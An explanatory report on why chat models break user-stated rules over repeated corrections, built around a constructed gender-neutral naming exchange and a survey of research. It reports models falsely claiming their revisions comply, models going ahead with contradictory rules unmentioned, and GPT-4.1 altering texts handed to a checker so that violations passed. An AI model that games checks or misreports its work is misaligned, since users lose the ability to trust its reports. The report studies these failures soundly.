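# Why language models break explicit rules under repeated correction: gender-neutral naming and other constrained tasks

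## The naming task and what a correction does

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to continue text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out requests. Many requests come with conditions. A user might ask for a summary of under two hundred words, a function that uses no outside library, or a list of names for the characters in a novel. In this report, a *rule* is a condition that the user states explicitly. Research papers mostly use the term "constraint".

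Most rules of this sort are easy to state and check, but models still break them. When the user says which rule the output broke and asks for another try (a *correction*), the model produces a new version (a *revision*) that follows that rule but breaks one the old version had followed. A second correction may only move the fault somewhere else.

Lists of gender-neutral names show the pattern about as plainly as anything does. The output is a handful of words, and a reader can check most of them at a glance, without following a proof or running a program.

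### A constructed exchange

The following exchange, including the lists of names, is a constructed example. A novelist asks a chat model for eight character names under four rules. Every name must be gender-neutral, no two may start with the same letter, none may have more than two syllables, and none may be Alex, Jordan, Taylor or Riley, which the novelist has seen too often.

The first list is Riley, Quinn, Casey, Finley, Jamie, Peyton, Sage and Hayden. It is acceptable except for Riley, which is one of the four banned names.

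The novelist points this out. The reply opens with an apology and lists Rowan, Quinn, Casey, Finley, Jamie, Peyton, Sage and Skyler. Riley is gone, but so is Hayden, which the novelist hadn't complained about, and its replacement, Skyler, shares a first letter with Sage. The novelist mentions the two S's and gets Rowan, Quinn, Casey, Finley, Jamie, Peyton, Sage and Hazel. The first letters are now all different, but most readers will take Hazel for a girl's name. After the novelist objects to Hazel, the third revision lists Riley, Quinn, Casey, Finley, Jamie, Peyton, Sage and Marley. This removes Hazel but brings back Riley, the name the first correction was about.

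| Rule | First list | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-neutral | holds | holds | broken (Hazel) | holds |
| Different first letters | holds | broken (Sage, Skyler) | holds | holds |
| At most two syllables | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| No banned name | broken (Riley) | holds | holds | broken (Riley) |

For the moment the novelist's ear decides what counts as neutral, though two people's ears may well disagree.

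The four lists pass twelve of the sixteen rule checks, or 75 per cent. But the novelist needs one list that satisfies all four rules, and none does. The *joint pass rate*, the share of outputs that meet every rule at once, is therefore zero out of four.

Six of the names stayed the same in every round, so the problems were all in the other two places. Replacing Riley with Rowan and keeping Hayden would have fixed the list at the first correction. Both Rowan and Hayden had appeared by the end of the first revision, so a lack of suitable names does not explain the model's failure.

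### How a revision comes about

A model's output depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers set by training, and on its *context*, all the text it reads before answering, including its own earlier outputs. A correction can change only the context. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, developers adjust the weights in big steps before they release a model, and praise or blame in a chat afterwards doesn't change them. An assistant that seems to remember a user from last week is using stored notes, which the application adds to the context as text. The novelist's corrections therefore don't train the model in the way that an editor's corrections gradually train a new human assistant.

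The model also does not retain the conversation between messages. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", so either the developer resends the earlier messages with the new one or a stored conversation supplies them automatically. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same arrangement for the Claude models, in which the input at each turn is the whole previous history plus the current message. The output then becomes part of the next input.

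Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, write the procedure as a formula. If *x* is the original request, *y* an output, *f* the feedback on it and *M* the model, then the third revision in the naming exchange is

*y*₃ = *M*(*x*, *y*₀, *f*₀, *y*₁, *f*₁, *y*₂, *f*₂).

The model generates its next list from a text containing the four rules, three faulty lists and three complaints. The name Riley appears in that text at least three times: in the ban, the first list, and the complaint about that list.

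The writing itself goes token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, the software picks one, and the pick joins the text that the next step reads. The probability of a whole list is therefore a product:

P(list | context) = P(token 1 | context) × P(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

No term in that product guarantees that Rowan will be kept. Rowan's place in the previous list probably makes it more likely to appear in the next one, since models copy readily from their context. As an invented example, if each of seven sound names had a 97 per cent chance of either surviving or being replaced by an equally good one, independently of the rest, all seven places would stay sound about 81 per cent of the time (0.97⁷). Roughly one revision in five would damage something that was right. Choi and colleagues likewise note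 that refinement methods that regenerate the whole response at every turn "can overwrite spans that were already correct".

Some software limits how much the model rewrites. OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) describes a writing window beside the chat, for which the company trained GPT-4o to make targeted edits when the user selected text and otherwise to favour rewrites. Choi and colleagues propose going further by having the user edit the faulty words in the model's answer, after which the model continues from there. In an ordinary chat, a correction such as "Riley is banned" is added to the end of the context without marking any text to edit, so the model has to work out what to change and what to leave.

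Generating text token by token does not rule out planning ahead. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced Claude's inner workings and found that, when writing rhyming verse, it thinks of possible rhyme words in advance and writes the line to end on one. A model may therefore have planned part of a list before it writes the first name. Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible answer, where they can try a list, find a fault and start over. By default, Anthropic keeps this reasoning in the context in later rounds for its newer models and removes it for older ones, while OpenAI offers a setting that carries it forward on models that support this. If the reasoning is removed, the model has the list to revise but not the reasoning that led to Rowan.

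The naming exchange comes to a few hundred tokens, and Anthropic's current flagship models hold up to a million. A model with that much room would still have had the ban in its context when it wrote Riley again, so the explanation some users give, that the model had lost the text of the ban, doesn't apply here. Text can be lost in very long chats, because some applications replace the conversation with a summary when the context is nearly full. Anthropic warns in its tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* that such a summary may drop details.

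### Standing violation, regression and relapse

A novelist who gets the name Riley back will probably say that the model ignored the rule, but people use "ignored" for at least three different events.

A *standing violation* occurs when the user points out a broken rule and the revision still breaks it. Keeping Riley in the first revision, or swapping Riley for Taylor, would have been a standing violation. The constructed exchange has none, because each new list fixed the problem the user had just pointed out.

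A *regression* occurs when a revision breaks a rule that the previous output met. The exchange has three: the first revision breaks the letter rule, the second breaks neutrality, and the third breaks the ban. Riley's return is a regression because the two lists in between respected the ban, though it will feel like a standing violation to the novelist, whose first complaint was about Riley. If the revisions kept meeting and then breaking the same rules, the exchange would be an *oscillation*.

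A *relapse* can happen only after the user changes their mind about a rule. Suppose the novelist decides that the names sound clipped, drops the two-syllable limit and asks for at least two names of three syllables. If the next list again has eight short names, the model may well still be following the old limit. A relapse is harder to spot if the novelist lifts the limit without asking for longer names, because eight short names would then break no rule and nobody could tell from a single list whether the model was still following the old limit.

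Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, get around this by building tasks in which the old and new requirements lead to different answers. In their example, a shopper first wants four bags and then considers two. If the shopper settles on two, the correct total falls from $300 to $150, and a model that still answers $300 has relapsed. They also test the reverse, in which the shopper considers the change and then rejects it, so the rejected figure never applied. They call what seems to be the error in both cases "mentioned-as-in-effect" confusion, in which the model treats what someone said as what now applies.

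Finding a standing violation requires comparing the revision with the correction. Finding a regression requires comparing it with the previous output, and finding a relapse requires comparing it with the history of the rules. Choi and colleagues measure standing violations and regressions separately in logic puzzles, where a model fills in a grid of cells. Their Feedback Acceptance Ratio is the share of flagged cells that the next response corrects, and their Correctness-Preserving Ratio is the share of correct cells that stay correct. Both ratios can also be applied to rules. In the naming exchange, the model fixed all three flagged rules, so its acceptance ratio was 3/3. Three rules were already satisfied before each of the three revisions, and six of those nine stayed satisfied, so its preservation ratio was 6/9. A user who checks only the rule just mentioned will miss the three regressions.

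They also describe a failure in which the model incorporates the feedback but then makes new mistakes in the reasoning that follows from it. This matters a good deal in a puzzle or a proof, but less in a list of names, where hardly any name depends on another.

### What "ignoring" a rule does and does not tell us

User reports tend not to distinguish between these failures. In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *Assistant ignores latest instructions and overrides user constraints in edits*, a user complains that the assistant "ignores the latest instruction", "reverts to earlier interpretations of the task" and "repeats previously corrected mistakes". The first complaint sounds like a standing violation and the second like a relapse. The third could be a standing violation or a regression, depending on what happened between the correction and the repeat, but the post includes no transcript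 that would show which. In a column for Mint, Mala Bhargava describes what she calls the error loop, in which the chatbot apologises, agrees that the user is absolutely right and does the job wrong again. These two accounts are evidence that users meet the problem, but not of how often they do.

The simulation study *PersonaForge* (2026) sorts real users' correction messages by keyword. It labels a message "instruction ignored" if the message contains an expression such as "ignore", "didn't follow", "as requested" or "I asked". This is a sensible way to record what annoyed people, but it can't show whether the model had been breaking the rule all along or had followed it until then, or why it broke the rule.

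The forum post attributes the broken rule to the assistant putting speed of response ahead of accuracy, but its writer had no way to observe that. "Ignore" fairly describes the behaviour, since the assistant had access to the rule and its output broke it, but this does not show what the motive was, or whether there was one.

An informal experiment with names shows how easily people attribute a motive to a model. On a page called *Better Naming for Characters*, contributors to a wiki for the text-game platform Infinite Worlds describe growing tired of the same few names in every game. They told the models to list candidates, pick one at random and log the process in a hidden field. By their account, the models ignored the instruction, or seemed to pick a name they liked and fake the log, or followed the process and then used some other name. "Fake" suggests deceit, but the order of the text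 looks like a better explanation. The contributors noticed that the model seemed to write the story first and the log afterwards, and a log written after the name cannot have influenced it. When they told one model to put the log at the start of its visible output, it mostly didn't, but when it did, it appeared to follow the process, and the name in the log matched the name in the story. I would not rest much on this, because it is a handful of trials with no proper counts.

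### What researchers have measured about names

No published experiment seems to have tested gender-neutral naming under repeated correction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) comes closest. The researchers had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and compared eight ways of getting more varied names. When they banned a model's 20 most common names, other names came to dominate. One of the eight methods resembles correction. A reviewing program extracts the names from a story and requests a revision if any name has appeared more than three times for that model or in more than 1 per cent of all stories. This can continue for up to three rounds.

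However, the reviewer enforces only one rule, which concerns repetition across thousands of stories. The study doesn't test gender-neutrality, and it has no user who makes one complaint after another. Other studies measure how often a revision fixes one rule violation and introduces another, but they use formatted text, stories, reviews and code, so their rates may not apply to names. A model can damage far less in eight words than in a page of code, but nearly every rule for the novelist's list applies to every word.

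## Turning the rules into tests

A program can check in one line whether two names on a list start with the same letter. The check needs no outside information, and nobody will dispute the result. The ban on Alex, Jordan, Taylor and Riley is nearly as simple to check, but the novelist has to decide whether it covers other spellings, because a program that looks for "Riley" will miss Rylee and Ryleigh. A program needs a pronouncing dictionary to count syllables.

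Neutrality is harder to test because a name's spelling doesn't show whether it is neutral. Casey is neutral only because parents give it to both girls and boys, so a checker needs data on how the name is used. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, separate "logic" constraints, which code can check, from "semantic" ones, such as a positive tone, which require a judgement about meaning. "Gender-neutral" starts out as a semantic rule, but the novelist can turn it into a logic rule by using official birth records and setting a cut-off.

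### A definition of neutrality

Several countries publish how many girls and how many boys received each name. For a given country and period,

share female = girls with the name ÷ (girls with the name + boys with the name),

and the name counts as neutral if this share lies inside a chosen band, such as 30 to 70 per cent. The records give the sex on a baby's registration, so the share describes what parents do and not the gender of any particular person.

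The US Social Security Administration's *Top names of the 1990s*, which ranks the 200 most common names for each sex, lists 61,757 girls and 144,756 boys called Jordan. Girls were 29.9 per cent of the total (61,757 ÷ 206,513), so Jordan misses the band by a tenth of a percentage point. The agency's *Top names of the 2010s* lists Jordan only among the boys, with 64,502. The 200th girls' name in that decade had 16,043 bearers, so at most that many girls were called Jordan, and their share was below 20 per cent.

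A name's gender split can vary with the country and period. In the United States, Riley was 70.8 per cent female in the 2010s. For England and Wales, namestack's *Riley* page for girls, which repeats official figures, lists 280 births in 2024, and its page for boys lists 685, so 29.0 per cent were girls. Riley therefore narrowly fails the test in both places, as a girls' name in the United States and a boys' name in England and Wales. FlowingData's *The Most Unisex Names in US History*, which covers a longer period, lists Riley among the leading names with a split between 60–40 and 50–50. Over that period, Riley meets a stricter standard than the one it fails for the 2010s.

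A name can cross the whole band in a century. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025) reports that Leslie was 8 per cent female in US records in 1900, 52 per cent around 1950, and has been 95 per cent since about 2000. In England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics still discussed Leslie as a boys' name in its report on 2021 births, though one that was dying out, with fewer than seven boys a year.

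| Name | Births | Share female | Neutral at 10–90? | Neutral at 30–70? | Neutral at 40–60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casey | US, 1990s | 47.0% | yes | yes | yes |
| Jordan | US, 1990s | 29.9% | yes | no | no |
| Parker | US, 2020–2025 | 39.0% | yes | yes | no |
| Riley | US, 2010s | 70.8% | yes | no | no |
| Riley | England and Wales, 2024 | 29.0% | yes | no | no |
| Riley | England and Wales, 1996–2024 | 6.5% | no | no | no |
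| Leslie | US, about 1950 | 52% | yes | yes | yes |
| Leslie | US, since about 2000 | 95% | no | no | no |

The right band depends on what the records are used for. *Men Set Their Own Cites High* (2016), a study of how often scholars cite themselves, assigns a gender to an author only if at least 95 per cent of people with that first name share it. That suits researchers who want few wrong guesses. A novelist who wants to keep readers from guessing a character's gender needs a much narrower band. The baby-name blog nancy.cc requires each sex to make up at least a third of the people with a name.

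The natural choice of period is the character's year of birth. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* recommends the same for research-paper authors, and its example, Jamie, is on all four of the novelist's lists. Of the Americans born in 1980 and named Jamie, 80.2 per cent were girls, so a Jamie in early middle age fails the 30-to-70 test in the United States. A British reader might make the opposite guess, since *From Morgan to Frankie*, an analysis of the records for England and Wales, describes Jamie as largely a boys' name.

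Applying the test to the constructed exchange changes which lists break the neutrality rule. Suppose the characters are small children in the United States, so the relevant records are the Social Security Administration's *Top names of the period 2020 - 2025*. Hazel fails, as the novelist judged by ear, with a share above 76 per cent. But Rowan also fails, at no more than 26 per cent, and so does Riley, at more than 72 per cent. Each of the four lists contains Riley or Rowan, so all four break the rule, whereas by ear only the list with Hazel did. The novelist would have made three corrections without mentioning this rule.

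### How well models label neutral names

A user who doesn't want to look up birth records might ask the model whether a name is neutral. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having five language models sort equal numbers of male, female and neutral names from the United States, Canada and France. A name counted as neutral for a given year if at least 10 per cent of the babies who received it were girls and at least 10 per cent were boys.

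On the US names, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 97 per cent of the female names and 92 per cent of the male ones, but only 16 per cent of the neutral ones. Claude 3 Haiku identified 30 per cent of the neutral names and Mixtral 53 per cent. Llama 2 identified nearly 100 per cent, but only because it labelled almost every name neutral, and it identified 2 per cent of the male names. Adding the year of birth, which ought to help, cut Claude 3 Haiku's score on neutral names from 30 to 7 per cent.

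The band used to define neutral names explains some of this. If 88 per cent of the babies with a name are girls, the name counts as neutral under the 10 per cent rule, so a model that answers "female" is wrong by the label but right for about seven in eight of those babies. The published rules also overlap, because a name counts as female from 85 per cent upwards. BERT, a much smaller and older model, scored 91 per cent on the neutral US names after the researchers trained it on labelled examples, so the larger models may have struggled partly because they had not learned the cutoff.

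They did seem inclined to choose a gender, though. Sebo, in *What Is the Performance of ChatGPT in Determining the Gender of Individuals* (2024), gave ChatGPT the first and last names of 6,131 physicians in Switzerland. It got at most 1.5 per cent wrong and never answered that it couldn't tell. Guessing worked well there because every physician in the database was a man or a woman and most of the names indicated which, but it works badly for a novelist who needs names that don't indicate gender.

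All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how a model would do today. Even a better model would have the problem with the band, because it can't say definitely whether Riley is neutral until it knows which country, years and cut-off the user has in mind.

### Counting the names that remain

Once each rule has a test, the novelist can find out whether any list passes all the tests. If none does, every revision will break at least one rule, however good the model is.

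The method is to start with a pool of names, apply the rules one at a time and count what is left. *What's in a Name?* (2021) counts 98,400 different names in the full US records between 1880 and 2018, of which 10,773 went to both girls and boys. Most of those are no use to a novelist, because even a name given to one girl and one boy scores 50 per cent. A minimum count can shrink the pool sharply. In England and Wales, Rennie's *How popular is your name?* found 703 names given to both sexes in 2025, while *From Morgan to Frankie* found only ten given to more than 100 girls and more than 100 boys in 2020.

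The blog nancy.cc lists the 20 most common US names of 2022 that met its one-third rule, a pool small enough to work through by hand. All 20 satisfy the neutrality rule, and none is on the novelist's list of banned names. The two-syllable limit removes six: Alexis, Armani, Dakota, Emerson, Legacy and Remington. That leaves 14: Ari, Blake, Charlie, Denver, Finley, Parker, Phoenix, Remy, River, Rory, Salem, Shiloh, Skyler and Tatum.

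The rule about first letters has to be tested on the whole list, because no single name can break it. The 14 names have nine different initials (A, B, C, D, F, P, R, S and T), and the novelist needs eight. These names alone allow 129 different sets of eight, so a model that fails at this task doesn't fail because the rules are incompatible.

Two more objections could make the task impossible, however. Suppose the novelist now objects to names that are also well-known places and rejects Phoenix, Denver, Salem and Shiloh. That leaves ten names with eight different initials, just enough for a list of eight. If the novelist then rejects Blake, the remaining nine names have only seven initials, so no valid list exists. Nothing in the conversation would show that this had happened, and the novelist would notice only that the model had started to get worse.

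"No valid list" here means none within this pool. The blog's author found hundreds of neutral names in the 2022 records, and using those would probably make the task possible again, though the names would be rarer. If the novelist insists on familiar names, the task very quickly becomes impossible, because only Charlie, Parker and River are among both the 200 most common boys' names and the 200 most common girls' names for 2020 to 2025.

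### Whether models report rules that conflict

*ConInstruct*, presented by He, Zhang and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, tests whether models point out contradictory rules in writing tasks such as emails, stories and reviews. The researchers began with 100 short requests and had GPT-4o add six kinds of rules, covering things like length, keywords and style. GPT-4o then wrote further rules that each contradicted an existing one, and human annotators corrected the results. In one example, an email must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Adding one contradiction at a time gave 864 requests.

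The researchers first asked models directly whether a request contained conflicting rules. They scored the answers by F1, a measure that combines how many of the conflicts a model finds with how many of the conflicts it reports are real. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5 per cent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 and GPT-4o 84.9. Small models did far worse, some below random guessing. Several models also had more trouble when the two rules were of different kinds, for instance when one required an opening phrase and another banned a word in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 92.7 to 74.6 per cent on such pairs.

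They then gave the models similar requests as ordinary tasks, without asking about conflicts. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o went ahead without mentioning them in 97.5 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which had been the best at detecting conflicts, did so in 96 per cent. Claude 4.5 Sonnet raised the problem most often, in 45 per cent of cases, usually by asking the user what to do. With five or six conflicts, it asked in 83 per cent.

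The models could usually spot a contradiction when asked, but they usually didn't mention it otherwise. Instructing them to look for conflicts and ask about them helped a great deal, but it also produced false alarms. With that instruction, GPT-4o went from questioning 1 in 100 conflicting requests to questioning 96, but it also questioned 40 out of 100 requests that had nothing wrong with them. For the novelist, an unnecessary question takes one message to answer, which is less work than several rounds of correction that can't succeed.

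When a model does go ahead, it has to drop a rule, and the order of the rules affects which one. GPT-4o met 87 per cent of the original rules when nothing contradicted them. This fell to 65 per cent when a contradicting rule came earlier in the request and to 44 per cent when it came later. A correction always comes after the original rules, so if it conflicts with one of them, the model may be more likely to drop the older rule. That is an extrapolation, since He and colleagues put all the rules in a single message.

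A bigger difference from the naming task is that the study tests contradictions that are plain from the wording, such as a request for exactly five sentences and at least ten. Once Blake is removed, each of the novelist's rules is still reasonable and any two are still compatible, and the conflict appears only when someone counts initials. The study's detection scores don't cover conflicts of this sort, which I expect are harder to notice. Its newest model is from September 2025, so current models may well be more forthcoming.

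### Self-checking and outside feedback

If the rules are compatible but the list breaks one, the easiest way to find the error is to ask the model to check its own work.

In an early study of self-correction, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models reviewing their own answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback often failed to improve them and sometimes scored lower afterwards. A lower score means the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

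Current models do better, at least when repairing an answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models improve answers that users had complained about in real conversations. Each model revised the answers once with the complaint and once without it, and a stronger model judged whether the new version dealt with the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger of the two, resolved 70 per cent of the issues without seeing the complaint and 89 per cent with it. Qwen3-8B resolved 26 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it.

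The 70 per cent is striking because a capable model fixed most of what users had complained about without knowing what the complaint was. This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because every answer in this study had drawn a complaint, so the model had few good answers to spoil. On these real conversations, the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's (kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The direction of the effect is believable, since it also appears in a cleaner experiment with planted errors, where kappa was 0.81, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

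In that experiment, the researchers had a model insert a mistake into a good answer, for example by reversing a condition in code. They then varied how much the feedback revealed.

| Feedback on a planted error | Gemini 3 Flash: errors fixed | Qwen3-8B: errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

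In the naming task, these levels would be "that's not right", "there's a banned name in there" and "replace Riley with something else". Even the vaguest message helped a little. The small model gained most from being told the fix, perhaps because it was less able to work one out.

The rows measure only whether the model fixed the planted error, not whether it broke something else in the process, which is the novelist's main problem. The study's human annotators reported that the answers were too long and varied for them to be sure that nothing had got worse. A list of eight names would have been easier to check.

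Su and colleagues studied the same question with explicit rules and repeated attempts, which is closer to the novelist's situation. They built a program that checks a text against each rule in an instruction and reports which ones it breaks. They then picked nine writing instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow, each with two to ten rules. When the program reported which rule GPT-4.1 had broken and how, the model produced a passing text for all nine in fewer than five attempts. When the program reported only that the text had failed, five instructions took fewer than three attempts, one took 11, and the model still hadn't passed the other three after 15.

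Nine instructions are too few to estimate a rate, but GPT-4.1 passed over half of them after being told only that its answer was wrong, presumably because the fault was easy to find. On the rest, it had to guess which rule it had broken, and on three it got stuck in a loop of retries. The program's own check decided what passed, so any fault the check missed would have counted as success.

### When the model says it has fixed the problem

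After a correction, a model's revised list often comes with a claim that it follows all the rules. Users may be tempted to accept that claim without checking it, especially after the third round.

If a reply opens with "Here is a corrected list with no banned names", the model wrote that claim before it wrote the names. Unless it had already drafted and checked the list in its hidden reasoning, the claim is a prediction. A claim at the end of the reply could be based on the finished list, but it doesn't prove that the list is correct, because the model may restate a rule correctly and still break it.

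The value of such a look depends on how well models judge compliance. Su and colleagues tested this on 820 texts, of which 429 broke at least one rule. In the simplest set-up, they showed GPT-4.1 the instruction and the text and asked for a verdict. It passed 347 of the 429 bad texts and failed only 2 of the 391 good ones. A pass from this judge therefore gave almost no information, since 53 per cent of the texts it passed were good, compared with 48 per cent of all the texts.

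That judge was unusually lenient. Going by its published precision and recall, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, wrongly passed about 50 of the bad texts, though it also rejected more than a quarter of the good ones. Still, these models were only judging finished texts, whereas a model that claims success at the end of a revision may not have checked its text at all.

Using the same model as writer and judge is also a problem because it tends to miss the same errors twice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the better of two answers, only one of which had fixed a planted error. It chose correctly in 87.7 per cent of cases where it could repair the error unaided, but in only 72.2 per cent of cases where it had needed feedback to do so. When Qwen3-8B judged its own revisions, it chose correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for a stronger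 model judging the same pairs. These results suggest that a model that overlooked Riley while writing the list is a poor choice to check it.

Checking works much better when it is broken into pieces. When Su and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge each rule separately and used a logic solver to combine the verdicts, the number of bad texts that got through fell from 347 to 81. When GPT-4.1 also wrote short programs for the rules that code can check, such as word counts, the number fell to 23. Many current assistants can write and run such programs during a chat, and a program's output showing no repeated initials is much better evidence than the assistant's own claim that the initials are different.

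Even then, the checker has to receive the original text. In all 23 remaining cases, GPT-4.1 altered the text while passing it to the checker, and the altered version satisfied the rules that the original broke.

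## The first draft: default names and several rules at once

When a model has to follow several rules, its first list often breaks one of them, before any correction could make things worse. One reason is that a model left to choose names tends to produce the same few. The other is that an output is more likely to break a rule when it has more rules to meet.

### Default names

Voss's *AI Names* describes an informal test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same short request for a novel character's name 100 times for each of several roles. It named the software developer Marcus Chen all 100 times. If that name had a probability of 97 per cent, there would be only a one-in-twenty chance of getting it 100 times in a row, so the true probability was probably higher. The model named every female character living in York Eleanor, and 99 of the 100 male characters living there Thomas.

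The request for "the protagonist" is closest to the novelist's, because nothing in it indicates a gender. Of the 100 names it produced, 40 were Elena. Judging by sound, 86 were women's names and eight were men's. The only neutral ones were three Morgans and three Marlowes. This is one person's test of one model, and asking for a single name shows only the names the model gives most often. Asking for eight at once would force it to include less common ones.

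Larger studies find the same narrow range of names in stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5 per cent of them, Mara in 16.7 per cent and Elara in 13.1 per cent. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary English novels.

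They then looked for the source in the training data of OLMo 3, one of the few models whose data is public. Of the 78,958 stories in the later part of its training, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words most typical of the generated stories, including Elias. The proportion was 3 per cent in the examples the model learned to imitate and 8 to 11 per cent in the stages that reward preferred answers. A small amount of data may therefore have had a large effect, but nobody tested this by retraining the model without those stories.

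Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that a model typically gave its most frequent name to more than a fifth of its characters. Telling models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Banning a model's 20 most common names cut the top name's share to 8 per cent, but in the English stories it also cut the share of characters whose names appear in US birth records from 52 to 20 per cent. The novelist's test for neutrality counts the girls and boys given a name, so it can't classify an invented one. Banning four names should cause much less of this problem than banning 20, but the ban and the neutrality rule still make each other harder to follow.

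### Habits about gender

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models complete very short stories about a talking animal, 23,800 times in all. In the opening line, a bear, a cat or one of five other animals announced a trip to a farm, kitchen, river or store, with no sign of its gender. The researchers recorded the pronouns in the continuation. The animal was "he" in 40.6 per cent of stories and "she" in 2.2 per cent. In the other 57.2 per cent, the model used "it" or repeated a noun such as "the pig". The share of stories using "he" ranged from 11.5 per cent for OLMo 3 to 65.2 per cent for GPT-5.1.

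About 1,300 people had earlier completed nearly the same line for The Pudding, a data-journalism outlet, always with the story set at the river. They wrote "he" in 39.8 per cent of their stories and "she" in 13.4 per cent. The models wrote "he" in 31.6 per cent of their river stories and "she" in 2.8 per cent. The models gave the animal a gender less often than people did, but when they gave it one, they made it female about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people.

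Models lean towards women in some roles and men in others. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined ten models' stories about people in 106 occupations and found more women than men. In Voss's counts, the protagonists were mostly women and the plumbers were all men. In each case the model tends to default to a gender that nobody requested, and the neutrality rule has to override that default.

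Models tend to use gender-neutral wording when the gender is in an ordinary noun rather than a name. Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs’ revisions*, asked four models, including GPT-4o, to improve sentences containing words such as "fireman", "firewoman" or "firefighter". Over 14,229 requests, the models replaced gendered forms more often than neutral ones, usually with a neutral alternative.

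How often the models replaced gendered words depended on the surrounding wording. In one example, a model kept "fireman" when the request mentioned "his" web page, but changed it to "firefighter" when the request stated that the man uses he/him pronouns. The models also replaced feminine forms more readily in sentences with stereotypically masculine content. A novelist therefore can't count on the models to prefer neutral language in general and has to state the rule.

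### Neutral names and gendered pronouns

If the list passes and the novelist then asks for a scene with Casey, the first "he" or "she" will give Casey a gender, even though the name is neutral.

Watson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, measured this in nine older models, the newest being Llama 3.1. They used 40 names, half of them neutral, in sentences such as "Hayden left ___ computer on", and compared the probability of a form of "they" with those of "he" and "she". For Llama 3.1, their fitted regression implies that "they" had roughly a 4 per cent share by default. After a sentence stating that Hayden uses they/them pronouns, it had roughly 80 per cent. (Both figures assume the usual logit form of that regression.)

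The default seems to have lasted in the animal stories, where only two of the 23,800 used "they" for a single character. The stories used "it" as their neutral pronoun, which doesn't work for a person. Models can write neutrally about people, though. In an example from *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering in long texts, a GPT model summarizes a message about "my partner (Parker)" by calling the writer "an individual" and Parker only "their partner". If the novelist wants the scene to stay neutral, there needs to be a separate rule for pronouns.

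### The arithmetic of a whole list

Suppose a model overrides its habits so well that each name is neutral with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are neutral is

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

If each name is gender-neutral 19 times out of 20, one list of eight in three would contain a gendered name. The syllable limit and the ban also apply to every name, which makes 24 checks. If the model passes each check 95 per cent of the time, the whole list passes only 29 per cent of the time (0.95²⁴). For 95 per cent of lists to pass, the model would have to pass each check about 99.8 per cent of the time.

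The rule about first letters is harder to satisfy because it applies to pairs of names, and a list of eight contains 28 pairs. Of the 3,003 ways to choose eight names from the blog nancy.cc's pool of 14 short neutral names, only 129, or about 4 per cent, give eight different initials. Choosing good names without regard to their initials would therefore nearly always fail. A model has the earlier names in its context and can avoid their initials, but it also has to avoid using up the letters it will need later.

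These sums assume that one name's failure has no bearing on another's. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026), which concerns how well models recall several facts at once, gives limits that hold without that assumption. If *p*ⱼ is the chance of passing check *j*, then

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − *p*ⱼ)) ≤ P(all pass) ≤ min *p*ⱼ.

If each of eight names has a 95 per cent chance of being gender-neutral, the chance that the whole list is neutral can be anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent, depending on how often failures occur in the same list. The rate is lowest when every bad list has exactly one gendered name, and highest when all the failures fall together, so that one list in twenty is gendered throughout and the rest are perfect. Measuring how many lists the novelist can use therefore requires counting whole lists, even when the score per name is high.

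### Measured joint pass rates

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this kind of counting for written answers in *COMPLEXIF*. Their benchmark has 1,245 tasks with rules that a program can check. Each task is a conversation of four to ten user messages that state one to three rules along the way, and the last reply must follow all of them. The earlier replies are fixed, so the tested model writes only the last one, in a single attempt. The researchers kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had met all its rules at least once in up to eight tries, so incompatible rules can't explain the failures.

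Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models tested, meeting every rule in 48.4 per cent of tasks. The average was 25.1 per cent.

| Outputs that meet every rule | One rule | Two rules | Three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 23.9% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Average of all 14 models | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
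| *Average share of individual rules met* | 33.4% | 40.1% | 37.6% |

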